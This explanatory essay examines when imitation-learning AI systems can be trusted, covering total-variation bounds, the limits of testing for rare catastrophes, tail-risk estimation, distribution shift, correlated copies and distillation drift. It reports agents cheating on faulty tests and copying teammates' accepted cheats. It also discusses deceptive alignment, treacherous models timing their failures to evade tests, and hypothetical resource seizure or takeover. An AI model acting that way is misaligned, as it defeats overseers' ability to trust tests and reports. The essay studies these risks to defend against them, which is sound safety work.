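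The observation about control is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so we can't learn from history how many people would have done it given the chance. *AI safety seems hard to measure* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who must decide how much power to give each daughter before he gives up the throne, though he has seen how they behave only while he is in charge.

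The event inequality has the same difficulty, because P describes a person with the same powers as the imitator, acting in the same environment. If the assistant can move money from every account the company owns, P(B) is the probability that the clerk, given the same access, would misuse it. If 10,000 copies work at 100 times human speed, P must describe a person who could do the work of a million people, and no recordings of such a person exist.

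One reply is that an imitator of ordinary people should have roughly their abilities, and so could not take over even if it tried. Cohen and Hutter use it against a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a language model comes to treat its own output as a story about an AI that conquers the world, and continues the story. A human author would not know how to conquer the world, so a faithful continuation would describe the conquest without containing a workable plan. This reply is convincing for a single imitator working at human speed, but less so for many fast ones. It also makes safety depend on a limit on ability that developers are trying to overcome.

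A better reply is that even people who want wealth and power rarely want everyone to die, since that would include their families and friends. A good imitator should share this reluctance however powerful it becomes. But this supports a low P(B) only for extinction, because people have often attempted tyranny and large-scale theft when they had the opportunity.

The risk also depends on which people the imitator learns from. The company's assistant imitates one clerk, whereas a language model learns from millions of authors, a few of whom would like to do great harm. Suppose that one author in ten million would cause some disaster if able to, and that the model acts like a randomly chosen author in each run. Over a million runs, there is about a 10% chance that the model imitates such a person at least once. Better imitation would not reduce this risk, because it is already part of P(B).

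### What clean tests can rule out

The second premise requires the distance to be small. Even with unlimited recordings, it may not be possible to reduce the distance below some minimum, and likelihood training may leave it well above that minimum. The company might therefore test the assistant directly for the accidents it fears instead of relying on the distance.

If the assistant causes B with probability q in each run, the probability that B never occurs in n independent test runs is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about exp(−nq). This falls to 5% when nq is about 3. After n runs without B, the company can say with 95% confidence only that q is below about 3/n. A thousand such runs rule out rates above about 0.3% at that confidence level.

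*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts the rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation at about one in 16 million flights. To show that its assistant is as safe per batch as an airliner is per flight, the company would need 48 million clean batches, which would take more than 130 years at a thousand batches a day.

The limit depends on how often an error occurs, not its cause. If the assistant misreads every French invoice, testers will probably notice within a day. If it misreads every invoice dated 29 February in a particular format, the error is just as systematic but might appear once in ten million runs. A million tests would then have only a 10% chance of finding it.

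Tests also cover only the events that testers look for. Tests that find no wrong payments provide no evidence about leaked passwords, whereas a small total variation distance would limit the probability of either.

### Estimating risks too rare to observe

Testers can search for dangerous inputs instead of sampling inputs at random, but any feasible search may miss an input that is rare enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the network's internal workings, without finding an input that causes one. Suppose the network behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on one input in a hundred. Multiplying the 20 probabilities gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰.

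Multiplication assumes the features are independent. If they share a cause, they might be active together on one input in a hundred, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10³⁸. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges a version of this problem, in which a method that models the network one layer at a time misses correlations between layers.

The best results so far concern very simple networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, track how the statistics of random inputs change as they pass through a network whose weights are also random. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no instance of an event that rare. But the method has good guarantees only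 for untrained networks. Training gives the weights a structure that the method does not account for, and any dangerous behaviour would be part of that structure.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated how often a particular token would be the top choice of trained language models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that searched for inputs that produced the token often found none and estimated zero. Another method, which split the network's internal activity into two parts and recombined them as if they were independent, tended to overestimate the probabilities of rare tokens.

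Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. It finds internal states that come somewhat close to producing the token, then looks among those for states that come closer, and multiplies the conditional probabilities. This multiplication doesn't require the events to be independent. But the method has to start from an approximate description of the network's usual internal states, and errors in that description carry over to the estimate.

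*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses larger systems that act as agents. The method trains a model to show the unwanted behaviour more often, then corrects for that training when it estimates the behaviour's original probability. It handles one fixed input at a time, so the company would still have to know which inputs to examine.

### Failure in one situation out of a thousand

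The third premise is about where the distance is measured. Let s be the situation at the start of a run, such as the type of invoice, and let ρ(s) be how often it occurs. If the record includes s, and s occurs equally often for the clerk and the assistant, then

TV(P, Q) = Σ ρ(s) × TV(Pₛ, Qₛ)

where Pₛ and Qₛ are the trajectory laws for runs that start in s. The distance is therefore an average over starting situations. A TV of 0.001 allows the assistant to fail completely in one situation in a thousand, as long as it behaves exactly like the clerk in the others.

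Systematic errors are often concentrated in certain situations because their cause is present only there. Suppose one invoice in a thousand comes from Denmark, and the assistant gets all of these wrong. If the company opens a Danish branch and Danish invoices rise to 30% of the total, the total variation distance (TV) from human behaviour rises from 0.001 to 0.3, although the assistant has not changed.

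If no situation becomes more than r times as common in use as it was in the demonstrations, TV grows by at most a factor of r. With r = 10, a TV of 0.001 becomes at most 0.01. But r is infinite if a situation never appeared in the demonstrations, and it can be very large if a fraudster discovers the Danish error and sends only Danish invoices.

Plaut argues in a research agenda that such changes are inevitable for systems that work in general settings, and that developers cannot prepare for all of them in advance. An agent should therefore detect unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them, for example by asking for help, as Cohen and colleagues' imitator does. Plaut's argument is a good reason not to assume that r stays small. The imitator may still behave well in a new situation, but the distance measured earlier is no evidence that it will.

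The AI researcher David Krueger has suggested that, in some contexts, people's recorded actions may be best explained as the optimal way to achieve a goal. An imitator might then learn to do whatever best achieves that goal, which in a new situation could include seizing resources that no person would seize.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to explain all of its data, so a model in which people act like people almost everywhere but optimally in a few contexts would be needlessly complicated. They also point out that even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success. These arguments are persuasive against such an extreme mistake, but milder ones remain possible. For example, if the recordings happen to contain no fraudulent invoice below £500, the rule "approve everything below £500" fits them perfectly.

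### A thousand copies of one assistant

A bound for one run gives only a weak guarantee for a deployment of many. If the N runs are independent, coupling each imitator run separately with a human run shows that the distance between the joint distributions of all N runs is at most 1 − (1 − TV)ᴺ, which is never more than N × TV. The table uses a TV of 0.001 for each run.

| Number of runs | Limit on TV for all runs together |
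|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

These limits are exact if the clerk never makes a mistake and the assistant makes one in 0.1% of runs. An error that seems unlikely in one run can therefore become almost certain over a deployment, which normally contains far more runs than the tests did. If the assistant causes a disaster in one run in 100,000, it has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests, but it is almost certain to cause at least one disaster in a million runs.

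The copies also share their parameters. Suppose that unrepresentative recordings make training fail with probability δ = 1%, and that a failed run produces an assistant that gets every payment wrong. If the company trains one assistant and makes 1,000 copies, there is a 1% chance that all of them get every payment wrong. If it trains 1,000 assistants on separate recordings, the average number of bad assistants is still ten, but they will almost certainly not all be bad, so they can usefully check one another in a way the copies cannot.

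We can now put the pieces together. If the runs do not influence one another, the probability of at least one catastrophe is at most

δ + N × (P(B) + r × TV)

where P(B) is the person's probability in the situations that arise in use. The term δ appears only once because training happens only once. For a million runs with r = 10, keeping the imitation error's contribution below 1% requires a TV of one in a billion. For a predictable clerk and a class of 1,000 policies, the bound that Foster and colleagues proved would require 23 billion recordings.

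### When copies see one another's work

Copies that work together influence one another, so their actions form one joint trajectory, which should be compared with that of a team of people doing the same work. Recordings of people working alone are not enough for this comparison, because they do not show how people respond to one another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much the presence of other agents can matter. Each AI agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

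When agents running one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Agents working in teams, with the same model parameters, could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If four agents each cheated independently with probability 7%, all four would cheat in about one run in 42,000. If instead one agent cheats with probability 7%, its cheat is accepted, and each of the other three then copies it with probability 94%, all four would cheat in about 6% of runs. An estimate based on agents working alone would be too low by a factor of more than 2,000.

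Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

The effect varied a great deal, however. In the networks, cheating spread on one problem but not on a second. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents were also commercial assistants whose training went beyond imitation. The experiments show that tests of single agents can badly underestimate correlated errors in a group. They don't show that the groups behaved less honestly than human teams would have, because people also break rules more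 readily when they see others do so.

### Copies of copies

Developers often train one model on the output of another, which is called **distillation**. If each generation is within a TV of d of the one before, the kth generation is within k × d of the original person, by the triangle inequality. Whether the distance grows that fast depends on the direction of the errors.

Suppose the clerk overrides 20% of duplicate warnings, and each generation's rate differs from the last by one percentage point. If the changes go up or down at random, ten generations will typically move the rate by about three points. If the rate rises by one point every time, the tenth generation overrides 30%. A company that compares each new assistant only with its predecessor will never see a difference of more than one point. The company can detect the drift by comparing every generation with the original recordings.

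The distance can grow much faster if each generation also helps to produce the next. Suppose a clerk works with ten copies of the current assistant, and the company trains the next assistant to imitate the whole team. Any of the ten copies may go wrong, so each round can multiply the distance by ten and then add new training error. If every round of training adds an error of one in a million, the sixth assistant may be up to 11% away from what perfect imitation at every stage would have produced.

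People also learn on the job. A clerk who has worked for three years knows things that are in no early recording, so P for a long deployment includes three years of learning. An assistant with fixed parameters may fall further behind over time. If the company lets it keep learning from, say, the number of complaints, the assistant is no longer only an imitator, and the guarantee does not cover what it learns. Cohen and Hutter do not extend their argument to systems trained by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible over the long term. They consider such systems a serious threat and want regulators to restrict them.

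### Errors at chosen moments

Unlike the imitators considered so far, a treacherous model would choose when to fail so as to serve its own goal. The event inequality would still hold, because TV covers every run in which the model would err. But tests and training data might contain none of those runs, so the company could wrongly believe that TV was close to zero.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how this might happen, and Cohen and Hutter restate their argument as it applies to imitators. Training might produce a network that contains a **subagent**, a part that pursues a goal and controls the network's output. The subagent understands that training will change its parameters if it predicts badly, so it imitates people well during training in order to pursue its goal after deployment. This is known as **deceptive alignment**.

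Cohen and Hutter first object that the subagent has no reason to hold the necessary beliefs. It exists only because it helps to predict human actions, and its task ends when the network makes a prediction. It has never observed its choices affecting anything outside that computation, so the simplest view is that they affect only that one short computation. A subagent with this view would not plan for a later deployment.

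They accept that a good predictor needs to know a lot about the outside world. But they argue that believing the subagent's choices are connected to that world would be an additional belief, which no training example rewards. This is a reasonable argument from simplicity, but it may be weaker for language models, whose training text describes how companies train and deploy language models and includes some output of earlier models and people's reactions to it. A model trained to predict such text is closer to the dangerous belief than one trained only on a clerk's keystrokes.

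Cohen and Hutter's second objection is that training would remove the subagent. To imitate people, the network must contain a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the subagent is useful only if it approves that part's prediction every time, which takes no intelligence. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something that always approves, or use its parameters for something more helpful. The subagent could not prevent this, because it can only approve or refuse, which gives it almost no control over how training changes thousands of parameters.

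Cohen and Hutter say this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the design of the network. If the same parameters both imitate people and decide whether to do so, training cannot simply discard the subagent. They expect the decision-making to decay anyway, just as a network trained to recognise both pictures and music would lose its ability to recognise music if it were then trained only on pictures.

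That decay may be slow or incomplete. Training changes a parameter only if the parameter affects the loss on the training examples. If the subagent refuses only in a situation that never arises in training, the parameters that detect that situation may have almost no effect on the loss, so training would do little to remove them. The objection shows that training does not favour a deceptive subagent, but not that it would reliably eliminate one.

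Three of the other arguments also involve a part of the network with aims of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, suggested that accurate prediction requires a part that decides what to think about, and that this part might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter again reply that such a part would have no reason to believe its choices affect the outside world. Yudkowsky also argued that an imitator of human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out, since a network can calculate which emails someone would send to order computers without sending any.

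The third argument, from Paul Christiano, concerns simulated beings who feed the predictor false predictions at important moments. These beings would have to choose which world to imitate from some range. Cohen and Hutter argue that a model that draws directly from that range is simpler than one that also simulates the beings, so a good predictor would give the simpler model more weight. Cohen and Christiano debated the weight of treacherous models in 2021 but left this kind of question unresolved.

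Estimates of very small probabilities could help detect a deceptive model. The Alignment Research Center points out that such a model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. Even if this happens too rarely for testers to observe, it would give the model a higher probability of catastrophe than an honest model has, and a good enough estimate would reveal the difference. This method fails if the model misbehaves only in response to something specific that testers cannot imitate, such as the solution to a famous cryptographic puzzle.

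### A weaker guarantee from next-token training

Since the distance between whole runs may be large or impossible to measure, we might settle for a guarantee that covers fewer events. Cao and Vempala prove one for next-token training, using tests of limited size. Each test receives the beginning of a real document, followed by k tokens from either that document or the model, and outputs yes or no. The test's **advantage** is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's tokens and for the real ones, averaged over real documents and all positions in them.

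The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. The training procedure trains a network to the lowest loss possible for its size, and then does the same with a slightly larger one. If the larger network reduces the average loss per token by less than ε²/4k, the procedure keeps the smaller network. Otherwise it tries larger sizes. The theorem states that no test up to a chosen size has an advantage greater than ε against the network that the procedure keeps.

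The proof turns a successful test into a better model. Suppose a test outputs yes more often for the model's text than for real text, with advantage α. We can then lower the model's loss by at least α²/4k per token by making continuations that trigger a yes somewhat less likely. A slightly larger network can include both the old model and the test, so it can make this correction. If a slightly larger network cannot reduce the loss by that much, no such test exists, and we can conclude this without identifying any particular test.

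The theorem therefore covers common errors that a simple check can recognise within k tokens, even if they are systematic or correlated. For example, the clerk posts all of a supplier's invoices to one account, while the imitator flips a coin for each invoice. A test that compares each entry with the one before would quickly tell them apart, because the imitator switches accounts half the time and the clerk never does. A network that satisfies the theorem for such tests could not behave like this imitator.

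The guarantee offers much less protection against rare catastrophes, because a test's advantage is averaged over positions. Suppose k is 10 and an assistant acts exactly like the clerk except at token 5,000 of every 10,000-token run, where it empties the company's account. Only 10 of the 10,000 positions have that token among the next 10 tokens, so no test could have an advantage above 0.001. With ε = 0.01, this assistant would count as indistinguishable from the clerk.

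The tests also always start from real text, so they do not show what the model does after its own mistakes. They miss patterns that develop over more than k tokens, and harm that only a complicated analysis could detect, such as a subtle security flaw in a long program.

Making ε small enough for rare events is impractical. The theorem's network size grows as 1/ε⁴, so reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 allows for a network a hundred million times larger. Its running time may grow exponentially. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss on the true distribution of documents, so it does not cover the error from training on a limited number of documents.

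This guarantee can still be useful where the one for whole runs is not. For documents of n tokens, Cao and Vempala show that no test's advantage can exceed √(k × KL / 2n), where KL is the forward KL between whole documents. With 10,000 tokens, k = 10 and a KL of 2, this limit is about 0.03, while Pinsker's inequality limits the TV between whole documents only to 1, its maximum possible value.

### A large distance may be harmless

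The event inequality is a worst-case bound, and most differences between a person and an imitator are unrelated to catastrophes. If the clerk ends every email with "Regards" and the assistant always writes "Kind regards", the total variation distance between them is almost 1.

A large distance therefore means that closeness to a person cannot be the reason for trusting an imitator, though it does not show that the imitator is dangerous. The company then needs some other protection. For example, if its payment software blocks every transfer above £10,000, no single payment can empty the account, however large the distance between the assistant and the clerk. But such a limit works only against harms that someone has anticipated.
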